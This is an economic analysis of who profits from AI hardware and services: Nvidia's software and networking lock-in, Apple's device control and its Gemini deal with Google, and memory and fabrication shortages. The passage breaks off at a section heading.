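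TensorRT-LLM runs trained language models. It groups users' requests, stores parameters in compact number formats and supports *speculative decoding*, where a faster method predicts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them together. CoreWeave used it in the Rubin tests along with Dynamo, Nvidia's software for spreading a model over many GPUs. Dynamo let some GPUs process the prompts while others generated the answers.

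| What the customer does | Nvidia's part | What leaving involves |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a model in PyTorch | Little | Small changes to most code |
| Multiplies tables, computes attention | cuBLAS, cuDNN | Libraries that are as fast for this model |
| Adds kernels of its own | CUDA | Rewriting and testing each one |
| Trains on many GPUs | NCCL, NVLink | A different network, and tests at full scale |
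| Serves the model | TensorRT-LLM, Dynamo | Another serving program, tuned afresh |
| Looks for faults | Nsight tools | New tools, and time for staff to learn them |

Introl's *NVIDIA's Unassailable Position* goes through a similar list and argues that the costs of switching away from Nvidia multiply, so that a rival's 20 percent advantage on paper becomes a 20 percent disadvantage in practice. It offers no measurements. Losses of output do multiply, although engineers' salaries only add up. If a rival's chip reaches 90 percent of its potential in each of kernels, communication and time without faults, the customer gets 73 percent of the chip's potential output. A chip that should be 20 percent faster than Nvidia's would then be about 12 percent slower than an Nvidia chip with no such losses.

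### Why each generation needs new kernels

Engineers tune a kernel to a particular chip. They choose tiles of data that just fit the fast memory in each processing block, and that memory grew from 228 kilobytes in Blackwell to as much as 328 in Rubin. They also use instructions that exist only on certain chips. Ordinary CUDA code usually runs on the next generation, but the fastest kernels may not. Kernels written around the matrix instructions of Hopper, the generation before Blackwell, do not run on Blackwell, so engineers had to start again. Rubin can run Blackwell's kernels, but they need retuning to reach full speed. Ibarra and colleagues expect Feynman, due in 2028, to require another large rewrite.

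Nvidia's engineers redo the libraries for every generation, and customers who rely on those libraries mostly get the benefit by updating them. Customers with many kernels of their own, who tend to be the most advanced AI developers, have more work to do. Lock-in is weakest when Nvidia changes its design most, because these developers then have to rewrite many of their kernels even if they stay. If a developer would spend $150 million porting its kernels to AMD's chips but has to spend $100 million moving to Nvidia's Feynman chips anyway, leaving costs only $50 million more than staying.

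Designing hardware and software together lets Nvidia add features that would be useless without matching code. Its Rubin GPU can store each parameter as a 3-bit reference to a short table of values and look up the value during multiplication. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs about 1,490 gigabytes in a common 4-bit format and about 1,090 in the new one. At 288 gigabytes of memory per GPU, the model could fit on four GPUs instead of six. Whether its answers would be as good depends on how well developers choose the table values.

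Joint design has also failed. Ampere, an earlier generation of Nvidia chips, could calculate faster if developers removed half of a model's parameters in a regular pattern. According to SemiAnalysis, nobody used the feature because it meant cutting down a model and retraining it. Nvidia controls the chip and the libraries, but other companies design most of the important models, so Nvidia has to persuade them to cooperate.

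### How 72 GPUs work as one

A large model does not fit on one GPU, so the operator has to divide it. Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which most of the parameters belong to separate sub-networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In a Vera Rubin rack, the operator can spread the experts over 72 GPUs. At each stage of the calculation, every GPU sends its tokens to the GPUs that hold the right experts and waits for the results before starting the next stage. If the links between GPUs were slow, these expensive chips would spend much of their time waiting.

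Nvidia connects the GPUs in a rack with NVLink, a set of links and switch chips that lets any GPU exchange data directly with any other. According to rick-brick.pages.dev (2026), the sixth generation of NVLink carries 3.6 terabytes a second per GPU, twice as much as the fifth. That is about 260 terabytes a second across the rack. Together the GPUs have more than 20 terabytes of HBM. A kernel on one GPU can read and write memory on another, so software can treat the rack much like one large accelerator.

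The resemblance is imperfect because a GPU still reads its own memory several times faster than a neighbour's. Nvidia also does not lead on every measure of networking. Ibarra and colleagues report that the delay before data arrives is several times longer over Blackwell's NVLink than on Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Rubin shortens this delay by having the GPUs exchange fewer messages. The copper connections in the first 72-GPU racks were initially unreliable, and Nvidia worked hard to fix them. That experience now gives it an advantage over a rival building its first such rack.

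The rack ties a customer to Nvidia more firmly than any software library does. A buyer can't replace a few of the 72 GPUs with AMD's, and the power supply, cooling and maintenance routines are specific to the system. But Nvidia sells boards with eight GPUs too, which buyers can connect with other firms' network equipment. A commentator therefore went a bit too far in telling SiliconANGLE (2026) that companies cannot buy Nvidia's GPUs without its networking and software. Nvidia has also begun to let other designers' chips use NVLink, including some from MediaTek, according to the company statement in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. This means it can still earn something from the network when a customer insists on its own accelerator.

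### From graphics cards to racks

Nvidia announced CUDA in 2006 and released it in 2007. Scientists were already using Nvidia's graphics cards for calculation, but they had to write their problems as instructions for drawing pictures. CUDA let them program the chips in a version of the C language. For years few customers outside science had a use for it, but Nvidia still built it into its ordinary gaming cards.

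In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, on two of those gaming cards. It won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The network was too big for one card's memory, so they split it across both. Krizhevsky wrote the kernels himself, which researchers no longer had to do after Nvidia released cuDNN in 2014.

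The links between chips became more important as models grew. Nvidia introduced NVLink in 2016, and in 2020 it completed its purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of fast computer networks, for about $7 billion. In one quarter of late 2025, Nvidia's networking revenue was $8.2 billion, up 162 percent from a year earlier, according to The National CIO Review's *NVIDIA Continues Maximizing on AI Datacenter Growth and Infrastructure Demand*. That total includes NVLink as well as the products that came from Mellanox, but the acquisition still looks cheap.

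Nvidia presented its first 72-GPU rack in 2024, and Vera Rubin began shipping in 2026. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Huang, who co-founded the company and led it through these changes, resigned as chief executive in November 2026 and that the finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The large cloud companies had Vera Rubin in production within about a month, half the time the previous system took. Kerravala argues that Nvidia's real protection was always the systems, software and supply chain it built around the chip, rather than the chip itself. The quick start supports him, since a chip can't produce tokens until the rack works.

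### What the accounts show

In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion, 110 percent higher than a year earlier. Company-wide operating income rose from $36.0 billion to $77.5 billion while total revenue grew by $58.8 billion, so about 71 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. Nvidia's operating income in the two quarters to October exceeded the $130.4 billion that Fortune (2026) gives for the entire fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

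Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8 percent, slightly higher than the 73.4 percent of a year earlier. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, notes that complete racks combine processors, memory and networking parts with different cost structures. Reselling more bought-in parts would normally lower a company's margin, so the stable figure suggests that buyers pay Nvidia well for putting the system together. But a shortage would also let Nvidia charge enough to keep its margin stable, and its forecast of a margin between 71 and 72 percent for the following quarter suggests that its suppliers can raise their prices too.

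All of Nvidia's operating expenses, including research and the engineers who write its software, came to only 8 percent of revenue, so its current spending on the integrated system is far too small to explain its gross margin. Defenders can reply that the margin is also a return on years of investment made when success was uncertain, and that customers gained more than they paid. Even if both are true, most of the profit could still be economic rent.

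Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into hyperscalers and everyone else. The second group includes AI developers, industrial firms and *neoclouds*, which are smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing.

| Quarter ended | Hyperscalers | Other buyers | Other buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | about $35 billion | about $16 billion | about 31% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
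| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% |

The July figures come from S&P Global (2026) and the October 2026 figures from Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. The 2025 amounts follow from the growth rates Tunguz gives. Over the year, sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 percent while sales to other buyers nearly tripled. The theory of switching costs predicts such a gap, since the largest buyers can switch suppliers most easily. Between July and October, though, hyperscalers increased their purchases faster than the other buyers did, so they still want Nvidia's chips even if they are designing their own.

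Part of the demand from smaller clouds, including CoreWeave, depends on Nvidia's money. Nvidia has promised to pay for $102 billion of cloud and data-centre leases, $32 billion of it directly with neoclouds. Kress has said Nvidia will be selective about further support. Purchases that need Nvidia's backing are weaker evidence of the system's value than purchases that buyers fund themselves. The split is also a poor guide to who uses the chips, since AI developers such as Anthropic rent many of theirs through the large clouds.

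### If developers use PyTorch, does CUDA matter?

Most people who build AI models write in PyTorch and have never written a CUDA kernel. If PyTorch ran equally well on every chip, they could easily switch suppliers, and twenty years of Nvidia software would be worth little. Patel (2023) argued in *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* that this was happening as PyTorch 2.0 arrived alongside Triton, an OpenAI language that makes kernels easier to write and does not depend on Nvidia's libraries. Nvidia's annual revenue was about $27 billion at the time and had reached $215.9 billion three years later.

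This growth suggests that portable code removes only one of customers' reasons to stay with Nvidia. It doesn't refute Patel's technical point, because a company can sell more while its customers become freer to leave. Patel now says that the so-called CUDA moat was never really about CUDA, and emphasizes joint design.

Defenders reply that PyTorch passes the work down to kernels, and a chip with bad kernels is slow or gives wrong answers. AMD's experience supports them. On paper, its MI300X accelerator matched Nvidia's chips of the time. But Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *AMD 2.0*, report that until December 2024 PyTorch's automatic tests, which check every change to the framework, did not run on any MI300X, so a change that broke something on AMD's chip could reach users before anyone noticed. After SemiAnalysis criticised AMD, the company put more effort into its software, which improved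 quickly. In July 2026, Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, still described unstable development clusters at AMD, though they had long since abandoned their original view that AMD had no chance of catching up.

*CUDA Proves Nvidia Is a Software Company*, an essay on askhoma.pages.dev, argues that very few engineers can write good kernels and that many of them already work for Nvidia. It compares the company to Apple, whose phones sell partly because of the software and developers around them. The essay also says that coding agents struggle with kernels, but that weakness is unlikely to protect Nvidia for long. The Next Web's *Nvidia's real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* counts coding agents among the first credible threats to CUDA.

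The reply is most convincing for very large training runs. Suppose each GPU in a cluster of 10,000 fails once every five years on average. A GPU then fails somewhere in the cluster every 4.4 hours, and all the GPUs have to stop because they work on the same model. If finding the fault, restarting and repeating the lost work takes half an hour, the cluster loses about 11 percent of its output. If better tools cut this to ten minutes, it loses about 4 percent. PyTorch alone can't reduce the loss this much, because the faults are in chips, cables, drivers and communication software. In the cost example above, where 10 percent of output was worth $5,000 a chip, the better tools are worth nearly $4,000 a chip.

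These advantages are real, but the biggest customers can pay to overcome them, as they can pay for porting. If poor software cuts output by 10 percent, a company with 500,000 of the rival's chips loses $2.5 billion at the same rate. It can hire hundreds of specialists for much less, and a rival eager for the order will lend it more of them. A company with 1,000 chips loses $5 million from the same drop in output, enough to pay perhaps ten specialists for a year, if it can find them.

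## The case that Apple profits from AI by controlling the device

People who expect Apple to profit from AI argue that its hold on iPhone owners matters more than owning the best model. These owners are individuals who replace a phone every few years and already have their messages, photos, contacts and payment details on it. Nvidia's biggest customers, by contrast, can hire engineers and move to another chip. A company with a better assistant still has to reach iPhone owners through a device and an operating system that Apple controls, and often through a payment system from which Apple takes a share. If several companies can offer a good enough model, Apple can make them compete to supply it, pay the winner a modest fee and keep its own relationship with the customer.

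The argument fails if one supplier's model is much better than the others, or if people change phones to get a better assistant. But Apple has an advantage over most buyers of AI models because it can answer many requests on hardware its customers have already paid for.

### What an Apple chip can do by itself

Apple puts a phone's CPU, GPU and Neural Engine on one chip. The Neural Engine is a block of circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, and Apple has built one into its phone chips since 2017. All three parts share one pool of memory, which Apple calls unified memory. In a desktop computer with a separate graphics card, a program has to copy a model's parameters into the card's own memory, and the model has to fit there. An Apple chip doesn't need that copy, and its GPU can use much of the machine's memory.

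Apple publishes very little about the Neural Engine. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, worked out how it behaves by measuring M1 and M5 chips and reverse-engineering Apple's software. On a common image-processing operation, the engine was 3.8 times as fast as the GPU on the same chip and about nine times as energy-efficient. But the GPU was better at generating text, because that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read memory.

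A short calculation gives the speed limit. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), Apple's technical report on the previous generation of its models, describes a 3-billion-parameter model that stores most parameters in 2 bits each. That makes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. The phone has to read nearly all of it to write one token, so

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the parameters

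The memory in a recent high-end iPhone delivers about 75 gigabytes a second, which allows a model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 2 bits each, to generate at most 100 tokens a second. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the same model would take up 6 gigabytes and generate at most 12.5 tokens a second.

Faster arithmetic would barely speed up the model, because memory limits it first. Bryngelson measured about 12 trillion operations a second on the M1's engine. The model needs about 6 billion operations per token, so the engine could in principle calculate 2,000 tokens a second, but the M1's memory, at 85 gigabytes a second, could supply the parameters for only about 113.

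The real speed is usually below the limit because some parameters take 4 bits and the phone also has to read stored results for the text so far. Speculative decoding can raise the speed above the limit by checking several tokens each time the chip reads the parameters. Apple's software uses this method for some tasks.

Apple could shrink the model this much because it controls the training as well as the chip. Its engineers simulated the 2-bit rounding during training, so the model learned to work with it. For the server model, they used a compression format designed for video game textures, which reduces the model to 3.56 bits per parameter. Apple's GPUs already contain circuits that unpack this format, so unpacking takes almost no computing time. A company that bought its chips from one supplier and its model from another would have found both steps harder.

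Apple's newer 20-billion-parameter model has a different problem. It is held in flash storage, which is far slower than working memory. Most mixture-of-experts models choose new experts for every token. In *Paging the Experts*, Shams (2026) ran such a model from storage on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The model had 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time, and the phone generated only 2 to 3 tokens a second. With the smallest cache of experts in working memory, it had to fetch more than half a gigabyte from storage for each token.

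Apple avoids this by choosing the experts when the model reads the prompt and changing them only occasionally as it writes. If the new model also uses 2 bits per parameter, the 4 billion active parameters at its largest setting take up 1 gigabyte, and it could write up to 75 tokens a second. Shams's software was one researcher's project, but the gap is wide enough to support Apple's reason for the design.

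At its smallest setting, the model reads text aloud and takes dictation. In Apple's own tests, listeners rated its voice 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for the old voice. They preferred its dictation in 44.7 percent of comparisons and the old system's in 17.6 percent. Phone owners would probably notice these improvements, and their use of the features adds nothing to Apple's cloud bill.

### Where a Siri AI request runs

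Apple built five models for the 2026 release.

| Model | Where it runs | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | Short text tasks, such as summaries |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On Apple's most capable devices | Voice, dictation, images |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Creating and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia GPUs in Google's data centres | Complex reasoning, tasks that use software tools |

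Stan (2026), in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*, says the new Siri runs on a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on Nvidia chips. By Apple's account, this can be true only of the AFM 3 Cloud Pro model, and Nvidia claims a role in only some of the features. Apple has not published the share of requests each model handles.

Apple's evaluations suggest that the Nvidia-based model is better, but not by a huge margin. Overall satisfaction with its answers was about 10 percent higher than with AFM 3 Cloud's for text and 14 percent higher for understanding images. If those averages reflected normal use, Apple could do without Google's data centres for a while. But they may understate what Apple would lose on long, multi-step tasks, which are the main reason for having the larger model and for which Apple gave no separate figure.

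Private Cloud Compute lets Apple use another company's machines without handing over its customers. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) examines how it worked before Apple extended it to Google's data centres. The phone first proves that it is entitled to the service and receives a credential, which Apple signs without being able to recognise it later. The phone exchanges this credential for a batch of single-use tokens. It then encrypts the request, attaches a token and sends both through a relay that another company runs. The relay can see the phone's internet address but cannot read the request, which the server can read without seeing the address.

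The system did not always match Apple's documentation. Dittmar and colleagues could use a supposedly single-use token two to five times, and the servers skipped a check on the credential's signature. Another weakness could let a server link several requests to the same credential. These flaws do not reveal a user's name, but they are a reason not to take every detail of Apple's design on trust.

Apple keeps a permanent record of all the approved hardware for the machines in Google's data centres. It requires proof of the software's identity from at least two independent suppliers wherever a compromised component could leak user data. If these protections work, Google earns money from supplying the computing power but cannot read users' requests, build profiles from them or use them to improve its own models. Apple also still runs its own servers alongside Google's (InfoQ, 2026).

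### What Google supplies, and who pays whom

In a joint statement on 12 January, Apple and Google announced a multi-year deal under which Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026). By June, Apple was describing the models as custom-built in collaboration with Google. MacDailyNews' *New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, said Apple used none of Google's assistant and none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys.

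These statements are compatible. Google uses the name Gemini both for a family of models and for the assistant on Android phones. *Siri AI is powered by Gemini models, but is not Gemini* (Lovejoy, 2026) also makes this distinction. Apple could have started from Google's technology and trained something different. One common method is *distillation*, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. MacStories guesses in *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* that Apple used it for the 20-billion-parameter model. Apple says only that all its models "shared a common initial foundation". If Google provided that foundation, even requests handled entirely on the phone depend on Google's work.

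Testers preferred AFM 3 Cloud's text answers to those of Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7 percent of prompts, and preferred the older model's on 8.7 percent. For the small on-device model, the figures were 45.6 and 23.3 percent. The improvement probably comes partly from Google's technology and partly from another year of Apple's own research, better training data and a larger training run.

Neither Apple nor Google has published a price for their Gemini deal. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model, which Apple then expected to run on its own servers. The figure may therefore leave out the cost of renting Google's Nvidia machines.

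Google pays Apple to be the default search engine in the Safari browser. According to documents from the US government's antitrust case against Google, the payment was $20 billion in 2022, about a sixth of Apple's operating profit that year. A witness for Google said that Apple received 36 percent of the revenue from searches in Safari. Courts have since restricted the terms of such deals.

Google pays Apple twenty times as much to reach iPhone owners as Apple pays Google for Gemini, one of the world's best AI models. People who think the device matters most can cite this difference, but the payments are for different things. Searches bring in advertising money, while requests to an assistant mostly cost money. The difference is also better evidence that Apple controls access to search customers than that it could easily replace Gemini.

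The two deals also affect each other. If Apple's $20 billion was 36 percent of the revenue from Safari searches, Google kept about $36 billion. If Siri AI answered a tenth of the questions that would otherwise have gone to Google search, and those questions were as valuable to advertisers as the rest, Apple would lose $2 billion a year, twice the reported price of Gemini. Google would lose $3.6 billion, but it would lose just as much if another company's model answered the questions. Google therefore has a reason to supply Gemini cheaply and keep a role in a change it can't prevent, so a low price is not clear proof of Apple's bargaining power.

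AI could reduce searches in Safari. Eddy Cue, Apple's head of services, testified in May 2025 that they had fallen the previous month for the first time, and blamed AI. Google replied that its total searches were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

### What a request costs Apple

Apple doesn't publish the cost of answering a request, but a rough calculation shows why it matters whether the phone or a server processes it. The table assumes a server costs $1 per million tokens processed and a customer makes ten requests of the same kind every day.

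| Request | Tokens | Cost of one request | Cost per customer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 500 | 0.05 cents | $1.83 |
| Plan for a day | 5,000 | 0.5 cents | $18.25 |
| Long task with software tools | 50,000 | 5 cents | $182.50 |

Short answers are cheap enough for Apple to give away. But a customer who ran ten long tasks a day for four years would cost Apple $730, more than its roughly $480 gross profit on a $1,000 phone at its average margin. Few people would use an assistant that heavily, but a small group of customers could be very expensive even if the average cost per customer were low.

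When the phone runs the model, the owner pays for the electricity and Apple pays no server cost. But if the model needed another 4 gigabytes of memory at $10 a gigabyte, it would add $40 to the cost of every phone. Spread over ten requests a day for four years, that comes to 0.27 cents a request, about half the assumed cloud cost of the day plan but five times that of the short answer. A data centre can answer short requests cheaply because it serves many people at once and its chips are seldom idle.

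A model that runs on the phone also works without a connection, keeps data private and may respond sooner, and other apps can use the memory added for it. Apple's cost of running the model this way is nearly fixed when it sells the phone, whereas each cloud request adds to its costs. But memory is expensive and is already cutting into Apple's margin, which makes running models on the phone less attractive.

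Apple has not always been able to keep simple work on the device. When Dittmar and colleagues tested an earlier version of Apple's software, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the computer, but summarising selected text or drafting an email reply went to a server.

### How Apple charges for AI

So far, Apple charges for AI mainly through the price of the device, as the theory of joint pricing predicts. The 20-billion-parameter model runs only on Apple's most capable hardware, which gives owners of older devices a reason to upgrade. Apple also raised many of its prices in 2026, but rising memory costs were a major reason, so the increases do not show what customers will pay for AI.

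Apple accounts for Siri AI as something it owes the customer after the sale. Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) quotes Kevan Parekh, Apple's finance chief, explaining that Apple will defer part of a device's revenue to cover Siri AI and record it over the device's life, as it already does for Maps and iCloud. If Apple assigned $20 of a $1,000 phone to Siri AI over four years, it would record $980 at the sale and $5 in each of those years. The customer pays nothing extra. Apple records cloud costs under services as it incurs them, and Parekh expects both changes to affect gross margin.

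Apple also charges its heaviest users directly. Just before Siri AI's release, MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) quoted an Apple announcement that features relying on server models would have daily limits, with more access for a fee. In November, Apple tied higher limits to iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, starting with version 27.3 of its software. Khan's *Apple Intelligence is no longer unlimited* (2026) reports that plans with at least 200 gigabytes of storage qualify. Chawake's *Siri AI usage limits will depend on your iCloud+ plan* (2026) reports that subscribers can get up to 20 times the standard allowance.

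Apple has not said how many requests the standard allowance covers, and its usage terms allow it to change the limits at any time. Each device has a separate limit for each feature. Setting a timer or adding a calendar event does not count towards the limits, according to Hackett's *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (2026). AppleInsider's *iCloud+ subscribers get higher Siri AI limits, but not everywhere* (2026) reports that customers in some countries cannot buy a higher limit. Apple's support page describes a similar scheme for home cameras, with video summaries for one camera on the 2-terabyte plan and up to five on the 12-terabyte plan.

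This is a form of price discrimination. People who ask an occasional question get the assistant with the phone, while those who depend on it pay every month. If 100 million people each paid an extra $3 a month, Apple would collect $3.6 billion a year. That would easily cover the reported price of Gemini, but it is less than 1 percent of Apple's revenue. Apple could also spend much of it on computing, since $3 a month pays for only two long tasks a day at 5 cents each. The limits may do more to contain Apple's costs than to add a large source of profit.

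Apple can also earn money from assistants that compete with Siri AI. When someone subscribes through an iPhone app, Apple normally takes 30 percent of the payments in the first year and 15 percent after that. On a chatbot subscription of $20 a month, Apple would receive $72 in the first year and $36 in each later year, while the developer would pay for all the computing. A subscription bought on the developer's own website earns Apple nothing, and recent court rulings have made it easier for apps to send customers there. Apple does not report its total commission from AI apps.

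None of this income is visible yet in Apple's results. Services revenue grew by almost 10 percent in the September quarter, its slowest rate in three years, partly because of exchange rates. But Apple's executives emphasised iCloud+ to investors, so they evidently see it as a way to earn more from AI.

### Whether AI features sell phones

Apple's revenue rose about 15 percent to a record in fiscal 2026, and iPhone sales grew by around 20 percent in each of the four quarters. AI can't explain much of this growth, because Siri AI came out less than two weeks before the fiscal year ended. For most of the year, Apple was selling phones with an assistant that many people considered well behind its rivals. Ming-Chi Kuo, an analyst who follows Apple, argued that if the company is "doing this well without AI", it should do even better with it, according to WinBuzzer's *How Apple Uses Google Gemini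 Models With Apple Intelligence Private Cloud Compute* (2026). The same sales could equally mean that most buyers do not care much about AI.

A 2025 survey by the technology site CNET found that 11 percent of American smartphone owners would upgrade for AI features, down from 18 percent a year earlier. These respondents had not used Siri AI, and people are not always good at predicting what will persuade them to buy a phone. Still, the figures make it hard to argue that AI was already an important reason to upgrade.

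AI could matter more for keeping customers than for attracting them. Apple reported a record number of active devices in September 2026, so its slow start in AI had not driven people away in large numbers. This is good evidence that Apple's hold on its customers is strong, but the test was mild because iPhone owners who wanted a better assistant could install ChatGPT or Gemini. An Android phone might be more tempting if its assistant could do things across the whole phone that no iPhone app could.

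Sales after the launch will be more informative, especially if they differ between countries. WinBuzzer reported in June that Apple planned to restrict Siri AI at first for iPhone and iPad users in the European Union and for all users in China. If growth in iPhone sales then rose by five percentage points in the United States and by two in Europe, the three-point difference, adjusted for prices, exchange rates and supply, would be a first estimate of Siri AI's effect. Competition from Chinese phone makers would make China a poorer comparison.

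### Whether Google has a hold over Apple

In *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) warns that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google makes Android and sells its own phones, so it could keep its best technology for itself or release it on Android first. It could also raise the price when the contract is renewed, after Apple's customers have got used to a better assistant.

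Apple depends on Google for computing as well as for the Gemini model. Its most demanding requests run in Google's data centres, and it trains its models on Google's TPUs. It was already using TPUs before the Gemini deal, and trained its 2025 server model on 8,192 of them. If relations broke down, Apple would have to find other training chips as well as another model supplier.

Those who think Apple is in the stronger position reply that it can replace Google. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Apple had also considered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the joint statement says Apple chose Google after a "careful evaluation". Models are also interchangeable in Apple's software for developers. *What's new in AI & machine learning* tells app makers that they can use Apple's own models, Claude, Gemini or any other model that supports the same interface.

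Replacing the model behind Siri AI would be much harder than replacing one in an app. Apple has to fit each model to its chips, compress it, train it to use the phone's functions and test it in many languages. The companies announced their deal in January 2026 and Siri AI came out eight months later, although Apple had probably begun the work before the announcement. A change of supplier might take about as long. Because Apple adapts the models itself, its engineers keep the skills they would need to use another company's technology, but they would have to repeat much of the work.

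An example with invented figures shows how much this delay is worth to Google. Suppose Siri AI adds $10 billion a year to Apple's profit with Google's technology, but would add $9 billion with the next-best supplier's and $6 billion with only Apple's own. For simplicity, suppose also that the next-best supplier would charge nothing.

| Apple's alternative to Google | Most that Google could charge per year |
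|---|---|
| Another supplier, with an immediate switch | $1 billion |
| Another supplier, after eight months on Apple's own models | $1.7 billion |
| Only Apple's own models | $4 billion |

In the middle case, Apple loses money at a rate of $3 billion a year for eight months, or $2 billion in total, which adds about $0.7 billion a year over a three-year contract. Competition among model developers limits Google's price much more than Apple's ability to switch quickly does. If Gemini moved far ahead of every other model, Google could ask for several billion dollars a year despite Apple's control of the phone.

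The effect of a dispute would also depend on whether the contract lets Apple keep using the existing models after the deal ends. If it does, Siri AI would keep working but slowly fall behind. Otherwise, Apple would immediately have to fall back on older technology. The two companies have not disclosed which applies.

The price at the next renewal, provided it becomes public, would be the best evidence of which company has more bargaining power. A large increase while other developers offered similar models would suggest that switching is harder than Apple's defenders believe. A fall in Google's search payments to Apple could have the same effect as a price increase, so the two deals are best judged together. Apple would gain bargaining power by moving AFM 3 Cloud Pro to its own chips, or by using another developer's technology for even one of the five models. Google would demonstrate bargaining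 power if its Android assistant regularly gained important abilities a year before Siri AI did and iPhone owners began to leave because of it.

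## The case that shortage decides who profits

Apple can choose among several AI developers, but three companies make nearly all of the world's memory chips, and in 2026 they could not meet demand. Shortages like this lead some people to argue that the profits from AI go to whichever layer of the supply chain cannot expand quickly, regardless of its software.

Memory makers are their best example. Memory chips follow published industry standards, and no developer writes programs that run on only one maker's memory. Yet SK Hynix, the South Korean company that leads in HBM, kept 58 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia, with CUDA and its networking, kept 67 percent in the quarter to October 2026. SK Hynix came close to Nvidia's margin with no locked-in developers, so a shortage can clearly produce very high profits without software lock-in.

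### How a shortage sets the price

Suppose buyers will take Q accelerators when the price is 100 − Q. Each accelerator needs one unit of memory, memory makers can produce only 40 units, and the other inputs cost 10 per accelerator. The price settles at 60, where buyers want exactly 40 accelerators. After paying for the other inputs, memory makers and the chip designer have 50 per accelerator to divide.

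The split between the designer and the memory maker depends largely on when they agreed on a price. If the designer prepaid for memory at 15, before the shortage, it keeps 35. If it must buy at the height of the shortage, the memory maker can charge almost the whole 50. Buyers pay 60 in both cases, because the number of accelerators depends on how much memory exists, not on what the designer paid for it.

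A designer that already charges 60 therefore can't pass on a rise in the price of memory. If it does raise its price, either demand has grown or it was charging less than it could have.

Suppose memory makers can supply any amount at 15, and several designers compete. The price falls to cost, 25, buyers take 75 accelerators, and the designer's 35 disappears. But a designer with no rivals would charge 62.5 even with unlimited memory at 15, so a price of about 60 does not prove there is a shortage.

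### Why supply takes years to catch up

A new factory for advanced chips takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full production, as TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors in January 2026. The company planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on new capacity that year, and he expected almost none of it to increase output before 2027. Even in a finished factory, an advanced chip takes several months to make.

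The factory also needs lithography machines. ASML sold fewer than 50 extreme-ultraviolet machines a year in 2024 and 2025, and it cannot quickly make many more because it depends on specialised suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that polishes the mirrors. Processor makers and memory makers both want these machines.

Advanced packaging expands faster. It was the main limit on accelerator production in 2023, but TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in each of the next two years. By November 2026 Nvidia had also added suppliers of packaging and of substrates, the boards on which packaged chips sit, according to Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's earnings call.

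HBM production is harder to expand because many stacks fail. A stack can contain 12 layers of memory, and one bad connection can ruin all of it. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of bonding correctly, 89 percent of stacks work, but at 97 percent only 69 percent do. Taller stacks hold more data but fail more often. Micron estimates that HBM also takes roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so every gigabyte made for an accelerator removes about three from the supply for phones and computers.

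A finished accelerator still needs a building with electricity. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Jensen Huang, then chief executive, said that customers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. But smaller clouds have been adding capacity quickly. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it supplies to have 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier.

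Suppliers also hold back on purpose, because they are afraid of building too much. The example shows why.

| Memory output | Price of an accelerator | Left after other inputs, per accelerator | Left in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 45 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 2,000 |
| 70 | 30 | 20 | 1,400 |

Suppose three equal memory makers collect everything in the last column. Together they would gain nothing from raising output from 40 to 50, even if the new factories were free. But expanding alone looks attractive to each of them. If one adds 10 units and the others add none, its earnings rise from 667 to 933, while each of the others drops to 533. If all three add 10 units, each earns only 467 and still has to pay for its factories. The memory industry has repeatedly built too little and then too much.

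Supply has still grown fast. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it had grown about sixfold. Part of the increase comes from better chips, so the number of chips has grown more slowly. Demand must have grown even faster than supply for the shortage to last, and the shortage could end if demand slows or if new factories open.

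### What the bottleneck suppliers earn

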